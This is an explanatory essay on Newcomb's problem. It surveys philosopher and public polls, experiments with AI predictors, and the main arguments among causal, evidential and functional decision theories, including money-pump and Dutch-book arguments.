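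Two-boxing was the most popular answer to Newcomb's problem among professional philosophers surveyed in 2020, but most did not endorse it. Of those who answered, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one box, and 30.2% gave another answer, such as being undecided. (The total exceeds 100% because people could endorse more than one answer.) These percentages exclude the 40% of respondents who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

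Philosophers who work on metaphysics and epistemology were over-represented among those who answered the 2020 survey, and women were under-represented. When the organisers reweighted the answers for specialism and gender, the shares for one-boxing and two-boxing each fell by about one or two percentage points, and two-boxing stayed ahead. Reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody measured, such as how much a person enjoys puzzles.

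Decision theorists favour two boxes much more strongly than other philosophers do. Of the 48 who answered in 2020, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Even if those 48 were a random sample of decision theorists, the group is so small that the true share of two-boxers could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 83%. Among respondents who picked a side, about 77% of decision theorists were two-boxers, compared with 54% of other philosophers. Few questions in the survey showed such a large gap between specialists and other respondents.

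Specialists' preference for two-boxing looks like convergence, at least on a verdict. Studying decision theory may lead people to see that two-boxing is rational, but it may also be that people who already find the causal argument convincing are more likely to enter the field, or that students pick up the view from their teachers. The philosophy of religion shows how large such effects could be. In the same survey, 78% of specialists in that field were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Some may have reasoned their way to belief in God, but it is more likely that theists are drawn to the subject.

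Decision theorists also differ from their colleagues on questions unrelated to Newcomb's problem. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, specialising in decision theory has a correlation of −0.13 with one-boxing, 0.15 with preferring capitalism to socialism, and 0.21 with a Humean view of practical reason (roughly, that what an agent has reason to do depends on what she wants). Thinking hard about Newcomb's problem would not lead someone to prefer capitalism. It seems likely that the field attracts a certain kind of person, or that its members influence one another on many topics, and either could explain some of the two-boxing.

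Separating learning from selection would require surveying the same students before and after they took up the subject. The closest evidence on record comes from 217 philosophy undergraduates who took the first survey, of whom 40 favoured one box, 35 favoured two, and 142 gave some other response. Faculty members favoured two boxes, so opinion does seem to shift between undergraduate study and a faculty job. But only a small and unusual minority of undergraduates become professors, and that minority may already have favoured two boxes as students.

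Comparing the two surveys can also show whether answers changed over eleven years. The table first compares similar groups of about 100 departments in each year, then the answers of people who responded both times. The percentages are lower than those above because "other" here includes everyone who skipped the question or did not know the problem.

| | One box | Two boxes | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
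| Comparable departments, 2009 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.3% |
| Comparable departments, 2020 | 20.1% | 31.2% | 48.7% |
| Same people, 2009 | 23.1% | 35.0% | 41.9% |
| Same people, 2020 | 21.7% | 33.5% | 44.8% |

In both comparisons, the share of two-boxers among those who picked a side barely changed, from 60% in 2009 to 61% in 2020. These totals would not reveal individual changes of mind that cancelled one another out, which may have occurred. But the surveys could detect a shift in overall opinion. Among the same people, the share who would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five fell from 74.8% to 67.4%.

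Philosophers' answers to Newcomb's problem are also related to their other opinions. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a discussion on LessWrong, lists 17 groups with at least as many one-boxers as two-boxers. Communitarians in political philosophy favoured one box by 84 to 67, virtue ethicists by 112 to 100, and people who identified with the philosopher W. V. Quine by 33 to 22. With 100 questions by which to group people, some groups would favour one-boxing by chance, so each result on its own is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, a person's answer depends partly on broader views that further thought about Newcomb's problem might not change.

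Philosophers on opposite sides may not think each other irrational. In 2020, 70.2% of those who answered a question about rational disagreement accepted or leaned towards permissivism about belief, and 19.4% favoured the opposite view. The survey did not ask the equivalent question about choices. Someone could be a permissivist about belief and still think one-boxers are making a mistake, since a one-boxer and a two-boxer can agree about every fact in the case.

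### Magazine readers and forum users

Outside philosophy departments, one-boxing is usually the more popular answer to Newcomb's problem. Nozick tried the problem on friends and students before he published it. He reported that almost everyone found the answer obvious, but that they seemed "to divide almost evenly" on what it was (quoted in *Newcomb's Problem*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

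A larger sample comes from letters that readers sent to *Scientific American* in response to a July 1973 column. The magazine's columnist Martin Gardner published Nozick's analysis of them in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the problem, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Five recommended some form of cheating, 13 held that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that no such predictor could exist. People who write to a magazine about a puzzle are probably more confident than the average reader and may differ in other ways.

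The letters are more useful for the reasons they give. Many one-boxers did EDT's calculation and arrived at the 50.05% threshold. But some writers said they would try to settle on one box if the predictor made its guess after they had begun to think about the problem, and would take both if it had guessed earlier. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov would have taken both boxes to show that he was willing to gamble on his own free will, even if it cost him a million dollars. A survey would count him with the causal theorists, although his argument has nothing to do with what his choice would cause.

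Decision theory researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls they could find on Newcomb's problem. According to *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a LessWrong post about the collection, they concluded that professional philosophers tend to favour two boxes, while other groups are closer to an even split, with a lean towards one box. The post's author thought the other groups' lean towards one box looked about as strong as the philosophers' lean towards two.

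Most LessWrong users favour one-boxing, while most academic decision theorists favour two-boxing. The LessWrong result matters more than another poll of the public would, because many of its users have read a good deal about Newcomb's problem. But if study alone produced the agreement within each community, it would be odd for the two to reach different answers. LessWrong users mostly learned about the problem from people who defend UDT and FDT, and academic decision theorists learned about it from a literature in which CDT has many defenders. These shared teachers, along with self-selection, would easily explain the difference, although one community may also have studied the problem better.

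### Experiments with small stakes

Most surveys use hypothetical payoffs. In *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four online studies with 1,305 people, most of whom faced a version of Newcomb's problem for real money. Box A held $1 and box B held either $3 or nothing. The researchers told participants that an AI system had predicted their choice and had put $3 in box B only if it expected them to take that box alone. They did not say how accurate the system was. The system actually made no predictions, so taking only box B always cost a participant $1.

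For comparison, other participants heard that a random device had filled box B. The third study replaced the boxes with three short stories about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and a freelancing platform. It compared AI prediction with no prediction.

| | One-boxing, random or no prediction | One-boxing, AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Study 2 (601 people), no contact with the system | 15.3% | 45.0% |
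| Study 2, after a brief interaction | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| Study 3 (303 people), stories | 10.6% | 26.7% |

Pooling the first two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that mentioning AI prediction multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The one-boxing share was even higher, at 36.6%, when the predictor in the stories was a human expert, so the effect does not depend on particular trust in AI.

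The middle column of the table shows what people chose when a random device filled the box. Taking both boxes is then correct under every decision theory, because the choice is no evidence of what is inside. Yet between 15% and 26% of participants in the first two studies took one, perhaps because they misread the instructions, clicked carelessly or distrusted the researchers. A similar share of people in the AI groups might have taken one box without being persuaded by any argument for it. The difference between the columns is therefore a better measure of how many people responded to the prediction, and it ranges from 15 to 30 percentage points in those two studies.

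Those who did respond were not clearly following EDT. With these stakes, if p is the chance that the system predicts correctly, the expected values are:

One box: 3p

Both boxes: 1 × p + 4 × (1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Under EDT, one-boxing is better only if the chance of a correct prediction is above two-thirds, a much higher threshold than in the million-dollar version. After choosing, but before learning the outcome, participants in Study 2 estimated how often the AI would match their choice, and their average answers were 62.1% and 62.9% in the two AI groups. At 62%, the expected payoff is $1.86 for taking one box and $2.14 for taking both. One-boxers did not give significantly higher estimates than two-boxers. Some one-boxers must have been confident enough for EDT to support their choice, but the averages suggest that many were not.

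Naito and Shirado propose that people come to see the prediction and their own choice as two expressions of the same fact about what they will do, and then act to keep the two consistent. They call this predictive binding and do not regard it as irrational. Like the reasoning behind FDT, it ties the prediction and the act to a common source. But participants may only have felt that the two belonged together, and that feeling might not last through a week's thought, let alone idealised reflection.

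The researchers also looked for traits that distinguished one-boxers. Demographics, feelings about AI, and beliefs about free will and determinism had no detectable relationship with the choice, which suggests that Asimov's way of thinking is rare. One-boxers scored higher on knowledge of AI (p = 0.011) and willingness to take risks (p = 0.003). The result on AI knowledge counts against the idea that people one-box because they don't understand what AI systems can do. Both results come from exploratory analyses that tested several traits, so they need repeating before anyone relies on them.

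Study 4 is the only one in which people could learn from experience. Each of 201 participants played five rounds and heard after each round what the AI had predicted. The AI always "predicted" one-boxing for half the participants and two-boxing for the rest. The rate of one-boxing stayed steady in the first group and fell from about 51% to 31% in the second, though 31% was still twice the rate for the random device in Study 2.

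People were assigned to these groups at random, but after five rounds their behaviour had diverged. One-boxers in the first group saw a correct prediction and received $3 every time, so they had no reason to doubt the system, while one-boxers in the second group kept finding an empty box. This is a small example of agents settling into different habits because their surroundings differ, but it is poor evidence that they would still differ after reflection. Anyone who worked out that the predictions never varied would take both boxes, regardless of her group or decision theory.

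### From decades of thought to unlimited thought

Online experiments test people who have had only a few minutes with Newcomb's problem, so they mainly show what people choose before much reflection. Specialists are more relevant, and the evidence about them is mixed. Decision theorists agree on two-boxing more than other philosophers do, as we would expect if reflection led people to converge on it. But the gap would also appear if people who favor two-boxing were more likely to become decision theorists, or if their training taught them to favor it. LessWrong users lean toward one-boxing.

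The lack of movement between 2009 and 2020 is harder to explain by selection, because people who answered both times also came no closer to agreement as a group, despite eleven more years to read and argue. How much this counts against convergence depends on how soon one would expect convergence to become visible.

Suppose someone is 50% confident that reflection leads people to one answer. She thinks that if it does, a visible shift in those eleven years was 50% likely, and that if it doesn't, a shift was still 10% likely because fashions change. Seeing no shift was then 50% likely if reflection leads people to one answer and 90% likely if it doesn't. Her confidence should fall to 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 36%, which is a real change but leaves convergence quite possible.

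Suppose instead that she expects convergence to take centuries, so that even if reflection does lead to one answer, she sees only a 12% chance of a visible shift in eleven years. The same calculation then takes her from 50% to just over 49%. These probabilities are invented, and the surveys give no basis for better ones. The higher chance of a shift makes sense for someone who thinks that one side is making a simple mistake, since the main arguments fit on a page and specialists have had them for decades. Someone might choose the lower chance because they think the answer depends on theory that nobody has worked out yet, such as the account of logical dependence that FDT still lacks. On that view, experts in 2020 had no more of the necessary theory than experts in 2009, and so had no reason to answer differently.

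## Why fifty years of argument have not settled Newcomb's problem

Nozick's 1969 paper presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two principles: maximise expected utility, and never take an option that is worse however things stand (dominance). In 1978 Gibbard and Harper removed the conflict for anyone who calculates expected utility causally, because the causal formula and dominance both favour two boxes. One-boxers kept the evidential formula. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, note that neither side can win by appealing to expected utility, since each rejects the other's way of calculating it. Each side therefore needs, and has, an argument that doesn't rely on expected utility.

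### The argument for two boxes

The dominance argument has four premises:

1. The opaque box already holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent knows that her choice has no influence on which.
2. If it holds the million, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
3. If it is empty, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one.
4. If one option is better than another in every state that she knows she cannot influence, it is irrational to choose the other.

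So it is irrational to take only one box. One-boxers accept the first three premises, which only describe the problem, and refuse the fourth.

Nobody accepts dominance reasoning without some restriction, since it would otherwise justify the student's argument that studying was pointless. Both sides therefore apply dominance only to states that are independent of the choice, but causal theorists mean that the choice doesn't influence the state, while evidential theorists mean that the choice is no evidence about it. The contents of the opaque box are independent of the choice only in the causal sense.

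Nozick also discussed a version of the argument in which the agent could look inside the opaque box. She would take both boxes whatever she saw, and she can work this out without looking. On this argument, she should therefore do now what she knows she would do with more information. A one-boxer can answer that a good predictor leaves the box empty for an agent who would take both boxes after looking. To a two-boxer, this sounds like a reason to avoid free information about a box whose contents are already settled.

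Some two-boxers also reject the fourth premise. Spencer and Wells, who defend two-boxing, describe an agent who presses a white or a black button and receives whatever is in the matching box. One box holds $100 and the other is empty. She may press with either hand, but gets an extra $5 for using her right. A predictor has tried to put the money in the box she won't choose. It succeeds 90% of the time with people who use their right hand and 50% with people who use their left.

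For each button, using the right hand pays $5 more whatever the boxes contain, so the fourth premise rules out the left hand. But the averages are:

Right hand: 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15

Left hand: 0.5 × $100 = $50

Spencer and Wells think she should use her left hand. They replace the fourth premise with the principle behind Spencer's pluralism, that a quantity can guide an agent to an option only if it still favours that option once she expects to choose it. Taking both boxes passes that test in Newcomb's problem, but no option passes it in the button case. Once she expects to press white with her right hand, for example, she expects the money to be in the black box.

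This may be a better argument for two-boxing, but it is unlikely to persuade one-boxers. It still relies on measuring an option's value by what would happen if the agent took it while the contents of the boxes stayed fixed, and one-boxers have already rejected that measure.

### The argument for one box

The opposing argument takes its name from a 1981 paper by David Lewis, "Why Ain'cha Rich?". With a nearly perfect predictor, it runs:

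1. One-boxers leave with about $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxers with about $1,000.
2. The two groups want the same thing, have the same information and face the same problem.
3. If one of two such groups predictably ends up poorer because of how its members choose, its members choose irrationally.

The conclusion is that two-boxing is irrational. Causal theorists accept the first premise. A common reply to the rest is that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene (2018) objects in *Success-First Decision Theories* that this misdescribes the case, because the predictor pays for predicted one-boxing whether or not one-boxing is irrational. He thinks causal theorists should instead accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off, which means rejecting the third premise.

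Spencer and Wells dispute the second premise instead. One-boxers almost always choose in a room that contains more than $1,000,000, and two-boxers almost always choose in a room that contains $1,000. Someone who chooses badly in a rich room leaves with more than someone who chooses well in a poor one, so comparing their winnings doesn't show who chose well. In the buttons case, by contrast, every room contains exactly $105, so left-handers and right-handers had the same opportunities. Spencer and Wells conclude that the left-handers are richer because they are more rational.

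A one-boxer will say the rooms differ because of how the two groups choose. Whether that matters depends on what counts as an opportunity. If an agent's opportunities are what she could get given what is already in the box, most two-boxers never had a chance at the million. If the million instead counts as open to anyone who, for all she knows, will find it there, the two groups had equal opportunities. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) notes that Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, has proposed a rival notion of opportunity that blocks the causal reply. So the second premise contains the original disagreement in a different form.

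Followers of EDT have a further problem with the argument because they also end up poor when both boxes are transparent. Greene observes that anyone who leaves the $1,000 behind even then could ask both causal and evidential theorists why they aren't rich.

### Whether success can be a neutral test

Greene tries to make winning into a proper test. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist, who accepts a given definition of a cure and measures which treatments produce one. Similarly, a decision theorist can take an agent's goals as given, stipulate that her beliefs are accurate and her thinking unlimited, and work out which choices best achieve those goals. The experiments are done on paper, since the description of the problem determines the results.

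An experiment needs an independent variable, which the experimenter changes while holding other things fixed. Greene shows that the winner depends on what is changed and what is held fixed.

| What the experimenter varies | What happens to the prediction | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, to find its effects | It stays fixed, because the act doesn't cause it | Two boxes | Two boxes |
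| The act, to find its average return | It varies with the act, unless the agent can already see the contents | One box | Two boxes |
| The agent's decision theory, to find its effects | It varies, because the predictor responds to agents who hold the theory | One box | One box |

Greene calls a theory "success-first" if it does well in the third kind of experiment. He prefers that experiment because he thinks it would be odd if rationality kept people from their goals, as false beliefs, weak reasoning and bad luck can. He also thinks the experiment explains why smoking is the right choice in the smoking lesion problem. Neither the act nor the agent's decision theory affects whether she has the lesion, so varying either changes only how much she enjoys smoking.

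Greene excludes problems that reward or punish agents for the theory they hold. If a demon kills followers of CDT, that doesn't count against CDT, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu drug would not show that the drug was useless. He thinks Newcomb's problem should not be excluded, because the predictor responds only to which boxes an agent will take, whatever her reasons.

Even with these rules, existing success-first theories have trouble reliably recommending one box. David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out an act if planning it would once have been best for her. But taking one box was the best plan only before the prediction, and his proposal doesn't say which earlier moment counts. Edward McClennen tied the answer to resolutions the agent actually made, so an agent who first hears about the predictor when she reaches the boxes has no reason to take just one. Christopher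 Meacham asked which strategy the agent would have chosen before she had any evidence. But Greene imagines a prediction made at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent with no evidence doesn't know whether that moment has passed. If she thinks there is less than about a 0.1% chance that it is still to come, then on causal reasoning she should plan to take both boxes. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid this difficulty because it doesn't depend on time or causation in this way.

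Greene's version of success also favours one-boxing only when the agent could have adopted her decision theory before the prediction. If the predictor made its guess before she was born, her theory could not have influenced it. Greene says that an experiment on that case would measure how well some process generates agents, not the agents' own rationality.

Greene's framework makes the disagreement clearer, but the results of the experiments can't settle which experiment to run. A causal theorist can accept every entry in the table and still hold that only the first row matters. Greene describes the dispute as one about the proper independent variable.

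*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) reaches a more general conclusion after considering several meanings of "winning". It could mean avoiding plans that are certain to do worse than some alternative, but many ways of choosing meet that standard. It could mean performing well in the long run, or having performed well so far, but those standards require repeated attempts with visible results and some reason to expect the future to resemble the past. Or it could mean making the choices people already find sensible, in which case it isn't a measure of performance.

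Newcomb's problem is an especially clear example because a track record is easy to get. The experiment could be run a million times, and both sides already know what the results would be, but they disagree about what those results show. A reader of *Winning isn't enough* concluded, much as *Decision Theory Anti-realism* did, that anyone who defines winning precisely has already chosen a decision theory. Clifton and DiGiovanni don't think this makes the choice arbitrary in practice, because people can still reflect on which principles they find most compelling, but those principles have to be convincing on their own merits.

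### Attempts to reconcile the two theories

Several philosophers have tried to show that the causal and evidential theories don't conflict. In the early 1980s Ellery Eells used the tickle defence to argue that the evidential theory also recommends taking both boxes. He reasoned that whatever the predictor detected must affect the agent's choice through her beliefs and desires, and that once she takes those into account, her choice should no longer correlate with the prediction.

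The defence works only if it removes almost all of the correlation. Let a be the probability of a full box if she takes one box, and b the probability if she takes both, given everything she knows about herself. EDT compares a × $1,000,000 with b × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so it favours one box whenever a − b is greater than 0.001. A predictor that detects a small feature of her brain that she can't sense would defeat the defence.

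By contrast, Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that CDT recommends one box. Spencer and Wells call both his view and Eells's heterodox. Each theory has thus had a defender who argued that it gives the answer usually credited to its rival, but neither argument helped settle how many boxes to take.

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, tried a different amendment in 1983, which was to compare evidential expected values only among ratifiable options. An option is ratifiable if, supposing the agent will choose it, no other option has a higher causal expected value. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who supposes she will take one box expects the million to be there, and can see that taking both would get her $1,000 more. If she supposes she will take both, switching to one would only lose her $1,000. Only two-boxing is ratifiable, so an agent who follows Jeffrey's rule will take both boxes.

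Brian Skyrms found a case in which this rule does badly. An agent picks one of three shells, and a reliable predictor has filled them as follows:

| | Predicted J | Predicted K | Predicted L |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| She picks K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| She picks L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Whichever of K and L she settles on, she expects the other to hold a dollar more. Only J is ratifiable, so under the rule she must take J and get about $1, when K or L would probably get her $9. Spencer and Wells think the mistake is treating ratifiability as though it were infinitely valuable.

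A recent proposal combines EDT and CDT. Kment accepts in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that Newcomb's problem counts against EDT, but thinks a betting case of Ahmed's counts against CDT. In Ahmed's case, an agent who is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything must either raise her arm or keep it down, and either choice is a bet on whether the past and the laws have already determined that she will keep it down.

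| | Determined that she keeps it down | Determined that she raises it |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| She keeps it down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Raising her arm pays $9 more in each column, and she has no influence on which column she is in, so under standard CDT she should raise it. But the outcomes in the top left and bottom right of the table cannot occur, so she is certain that she will lose $1 if she raises her arm and win $1 if she keeps it down.

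Kment evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the decision doesn't affect. An agent should average the recommendations of EDT and CDT, giving EDT more weight the more strongly she believes those facts determine what she will do. This theory tells her to keep her arm down. But it agrees with standard CDT in only some versions of Newcomb's problem, and Kment has to restrict the dominance principle to allow for the others. How many boxes to take depends partly on whether the agent thinks her choice was determined in advance, which neither camp had thought relevant. Kment says his theory doesn't resolve several other well-known counterexamples to CDT.

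### Cases that divide causal theorists

The oldest of these counterexamples comes from the 1978 paper in which Gibbard and Harper defended CDT. A man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, whose predictions are very reliable, will be waiting in whichever city it has predicted he will choose. If the man decides on Aleppo, he has strong evidence that Death will be there, so Damascus looks safer. If he then switches to Damascus, Aleppo looks safer.

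James Joyce, a causal theorist, holds that deliberation in such a case ends in a tie, after which the man may go to either city. In Ahmed's version, the man can pay $1 to have a coin toss, which Death cannot predict, decide where he goes. Half of those who pay survive, and almost everyone else dies. Yet apart from the lost dollar, going to Aleppo because of a coin toss seems to have the same effects as going there without one, so under CDT it seems he shouldn't pay. In defense of CDT, Greene suggests that a man who has reached a tie needs some way to break it, and that the coin is more likely to take him where Death isn't.

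Andy Egan published another well-known case in 2007. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but not enough to die for it, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. He initially thinks he is probably not a psychopath, and pressing won't turn him into one, so with those probabilities he should press according to CDT. But deciding to press would give him strong evidence that pressing will kill him. Most people think he shouldn't press, and their reason resembles the concern with evidence that causal theorists criticise in one-boxers.

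Egan concluded that CDT is false. Joyce would let Paul choose either option once he has finished deliberating. Spencer and Wells keep CDT only for problems in which an option still looks best to an agent who expects to choose it. Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a verdict he would call wrong. Joyce, Schwarz, and Spencer and Wells still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The new cases have produced more theories that recommend two-boxing but persuaded few two-boxers to switch. Many philosophers seem more confident that two-boxing is right than they are of any general theory that explains why. Surveys measure agreement on the verdict, which is weak evidence about whether specialists are converging on a criterion of rightness.

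### How academic philosophy received FDT

FDT came from outside the universities, and its proposers presented it as superior to both CDT and EDT. Schwarz refereed their paper for a philosophy journal and recommended a second round of revision. The editors rejected the paper, and he then published his criticisms.

Some of Schwarz's objections concern the mathematics, because FDT has to suppose that a function returns an answer it doesn't return. Proofs by contradiction also start from impossible suppositions, but they accept anything that follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million. Schwarz knows of no good alternative account of reasoning from impossible suppositions. He also complains that the paper ignores predecessors such as Gauthier, and that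 the proposers' claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals on all "fair" problems relies on a definition of fairness tailored to FDT.

Schwarz's other criticisms would apply even if someone fixed the mathematics. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1, and you are certain you will never be in such a situation again. FDT says to refuse, because a good predictor seldom blackmails people who refuse. He finds this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and refusing can't change that. He adds that neither he nor FDT's proposers can prove their view from neutral premises.

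Schwarz also questions whether followers of FDT do better. Among people who are actually being blackmailed, followers of CDT do much better. In another of his cases, an agent knows that having a child would make him miserable, and believes that his father followed FDT when facing the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the agent would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So under FDT he should have the child, and followers of FDT end up with worse lives than followers of CDT. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT in a world like ours. But he would rather build a CDT agent that cares about others and has a vengeful streak, because it would cooperate with its twin and refuse blackmail without a new theory.

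A commenter on Schwarz's essay objected that FDT's followers rarely or never face the cases in which it does worse. Schwarz replied that it is better to judge a theory by its results across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them, but acknowledged that he couldn't prove this. They disagreed about which row of Greene's table to use. Not every academic dismissed FDT, and Greene thought it might succeed where earlier success-first theories had failed.

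### Four explanations of the stalemate

The dispute may persist because people begin with conflicting intuitions. Terence Horgan, who favours one box, described it as a stalemate in the 1980s. He had pointed out that "if she took one box, she would get a million" is true on one reading, in which the predictor would have predicted differently had she chosen differently. Two-boxers prefer the causal reading. Each side can understand the other's reading and still think it irrelevant to the choice.

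Elga's paper, written as a short play, shows how strong both intuitions are. In a causal theorist's laboratory, the electrical outlets predict who will touch them. If an outlet predicts that a person will touch it, it shocks her if she does and slightly harder if she doesn't. If it predicts that she won't, it never shocks her, but it plays a pleasant tune if she touches it. The causal theorist keeps touching the outlets and getting shocked, while everyone else walks past unharmed. In an evidential theorist's laboratory, a device has predicted whether she will shock her visitor today. If it predicted that she wouldn't, it arranged for the visitor to receive 20 shocks last week. So she picks up a stun gun for the visitor's own good, and covers her ears when the visitor tries to tell her what happened last week.

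The visitor thinks both are mad, but the two cases have the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and almost no decision theory implies that both professors are irrational. Elga suspects that irrelevant details affect people's intuitions, and that they may, for example, find it hard to believe that the outlets aren't ordinary ones. He thinks a full defence of either theory must explain why the opposing intuition is tempting but mistaken. If he is right, longer reflection should at least make each person's answers consistent across versions of the story. People might still divide into two consistent camps, and if their intuitions are basic, more thought would make each camp's position more sophisticated without bringing agreement.

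A second explanation, which accounts for only part of the dispute, is that people are answering two different questions, which act is best and which decision theory it is best to have. If so, reflective people should agree once they separate the questions. Separating them does resolve some of the dispute, since causal theorists generally agree that it would pay to be a one-boxer before the prediction. But Schwarz separates them carefully and still disagrees with FDT's proposers about whether to pay the blackmailer. The explanation also doesn't fit followers of EDT, who take one box because they think it is the better act.

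A third explanation is that the case is underdescribed. Descriptions usually leave out how the predictor works, what the agent can sense about herself and whether her choice is predetermined. Eells and Kment both think that such details matter, and so did the *Scientific American* readers whose choice depended on when the prediction was made. If missing details caused all the disagreement, reflective people would agree about each fully described version. The missing details probably explain some of the disagreement but not most of it, because a committed causal theorist takes both boxes however the predictor works, as long as her choice doesn't influence the prediction.

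Finally, philosophers may not have tried hard enough yet. Decision theory is a small field, and it lacks important tools, such as a theory of impossible suppositions. If so, opinion should eventually shift as people develop those tools, perhaps after the number of theories grows for a while, as it has since 2007. This explanation is hard to refute because it also predicts the lack of progress so far. But Schwarz complains that FDT's recommendations are counterintuitive, that the arguments for it don't persuade him, and that its formal theory is underdeveloped. A theory of impossible suppositions would answer the last of these, but he would still think you should pay the blackmailer $1.

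## Money pumps and Dutch books as a test between the theories

Comparing average winnings cannot settle Newcomb's problem, because each side rejects the comparison that favours the other. A guaranteed loss looks like better evidence against a theory. Suppose an agent accepts several bets that together cost her $2 whatever happens. She can see this by adding up the payoffs, without deciding whether to use causal or evidential probabilities. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a series of trades with the same effect a money pump. If only one theory led its followers into these deals, followers of both could recognise this as a fault.

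Arntzenius describes a money pump in *No Regrets* (2007). A customer gets orange juice every morning from a stand outside her door. Today she would pay 10 cents to switch her order for the day after tomorrow to coffee, but she knows that tomorrow she will want to pay 10 cents to switch it back. If she acts on both preferences, she spends 20 cents and drinks the juice she would have had anyway. She can avoid the loss by looking ahead and not paying the first 10 cents, so a convincing money pump has to work on people who foresee it. Arntzenius thinks her preferences are worrying even if she avoids the loss.

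Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, give another reason to care about such losses. A CDT agent loses nothing he already had in Newcomb's problem, and he may reasonably expect never to face it. But if somebody could profit by putting CDT agents in a similar situation, they would have a reason to do so. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books. It would be odd to rely on Dutch books to justify maximising expected utility and then ignore them when choosing between versions of it.

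### The adversarial offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller with two boxes, priced at $1 each. A buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do, and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of containing money:

Average result of buying: 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

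An EDT agent declines both boxes and loses nothing. A CDT agent cannot affect yesterday's prediction, so he values each box using the probabilities he had before taking his own choice into account. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Then:

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. So at least one box has a 50% chance or better of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he pays $1 for it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty and worth only $0.75.

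The seller can profit with less than 75% accuracy, as long as she is right more than half the time. If her accuracy is ½ + ε, she can replace the $3 with any sum between $2 and $2 / (1 − 2ε). At 55% accuracy, she could use $2.10. The CDT agent would then value one of the boxes at $1.05 or more, but the box he buys would contain 94.5 cents on average.

So far he loses only on average, and the dispute is partly about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a certain loss by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. A CDT agent knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he views that purchase as an outsider would, expecting it to lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

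Unlike the coffee drinker, he loses this money because he looks ahead. An EDT agent who expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so Oesterheld and Conitzer trace the problem to Tuesday's purchase. The seller doesn't need secret knowledge, because a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes, and she could sell them without looking inside.

### Replies on behalf of CDT

A causal theorist could deny that anyone can predict a CDT agent well enough, but people find it hard to be unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds. If the agent were a deterministic computer program, a seller who had its code could predict it perfectly.

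A buyer who chose a box by tossing a coin would gain $0.50 on average if the seller couldn't predict how it landed. But under CDT, tossing the coin is never better than picking a box. CDT permits the toss only when the two boxes look equally good, and a CDT agent may break ties in some other way, such as alphabetically. The seller could also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she saw one. Tossing it would then cause a loss, so a CDT agent would go back to picking a box himself.

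Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by asking how anyone could set up these cases. He thinks an ordinary Newcomb problem is feasible with present technology, because statistical patterns in people's choices would make the predictions accurate enough. He holds that taking both boxes is right in that case. But he argues that Newcomb insurance, a variant with a sequence of decisions, would require a predictor that simulated the agent's thoughts. Causal theorists cannot dismiss the adversarial offer as fantasy on that ground, because its seller needs only the modest accuracy that Neal considers feasible. They might answer that a buyer who keeps changing his mind, because each box looks worse once he leans towards it, is harder to predict than somebody facing Newcomb's boxes.

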